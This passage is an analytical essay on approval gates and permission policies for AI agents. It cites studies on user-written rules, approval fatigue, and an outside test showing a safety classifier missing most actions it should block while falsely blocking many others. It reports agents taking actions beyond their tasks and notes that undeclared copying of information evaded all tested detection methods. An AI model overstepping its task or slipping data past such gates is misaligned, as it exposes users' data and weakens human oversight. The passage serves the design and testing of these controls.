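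*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that letting users write their own rules didn't solve the problem. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 told the agent to ask and only 26 settled a decision in advance. Agents operating under these rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks, and users had approved 133 of them. But a flat ban on using private data would have blocked every unwanted use of that data and no action the tasks needed. Where such a rule exists, an operator would do better to enforce it than to ask the user.

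Operators should also be wary of treating past approvals as permission for future actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust in the agent. A gate that learned from those approvals could grant permissions that nobody had carefully considered.

### One approval per task or one per call

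Staging lets the gate ask for approval once per task, when all of the task's effects are ready. Suppose an agent performs ten tasks a day with 20 calls each. A person who spends ten seconds on each call needs about 33 minutes to review all 200. In the same time, they could review each task for 200 seconds and see the log, the summary and the Slack message together.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different approach, so they wouldn't necessarily catch 39% of dangerous tasks. Users also review plans before the work begins. Refusing a task that is ready to commit throws away finished work, which a busy person may be reluctant to do.

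Approving a whole task at once has other drawbacks. One careless click releases everything, and a harmful change is easy to overlook among 40 files. Asking for approval earlier also lets a person stop a mistaken task before the agent wastes an hour on it. If the agent needs a supplier's reply to continue, somebody has to approve its question before the task is finished.

A sensible compromise is to ask once but let the person refuse individual effects. Each Cordon approval already covers a specific action and destination, so the gate could present several together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let people edit an action before approving it. Other tools allow everything inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would leave it. This should reduce fatigue with little added risk, since the system can discard changes that stay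 inside the sandbox. A fair comparison of approval methods would give both groups of reviewers the same harmful and harmless tasks and the same total time.

### Tests that count false refusals

Automatic gates can look very different when outsiders test them. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of Anthropic's classifier by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich. They gave the agent jobs such as deleting old code branches and restarting services, varying how precise the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions:

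| | Gate blocked it | Gate allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Should have been blocked | 27 | 115 |
| Should have been allowed | 22 | 89 |

In the outside test, the gate missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, compared with 11% in Anthropic's test. The two results may not conflict. The outside test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and many of the test cases depended on whether an action went further than the user had authorised. That is probably harder to judge than whether a command is inherently dangerous. Another Claude model also did most of the labelling, and people checked its work.

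The gate also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, or 19.8%. At that rate, if five of 1,000 actions were dangerous, the gate would wrongly block about 197 of the others. If a person reviewed every blocked action, at most five of the roughly 200 requests would be dangerous, and the reviewer would soon get used to clicking "approve".

Independent testers could measure a gate's accuracy with pairs of workflows, one harmful and one harmless. For example, the same Slack summary could come from a confidential log or a public page, and a supplier's certificate could be newly revoked or valid. Some agents should also copy information without declaring its source, because every method Li and colleagues tested failed in that case. The gate's developers shouldn't see the workflows until they have finalized its rules.

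The test would need far more than 45 workflows. Even if Cordon's 45 had been a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 6.4%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence would take 299 harmful workflows with no misses, along with their harmless counterparts.

If a gate caught nearly all the harmful versions and released nearly all the harmless ones, an operator could let it handle routine effects and have people review only the rest. If it stopped the harmful versions only by stopping the harmless ones too, the operator would do better with fixed limits on destinations, formats and amounts, which cost less to run and are easier to check.
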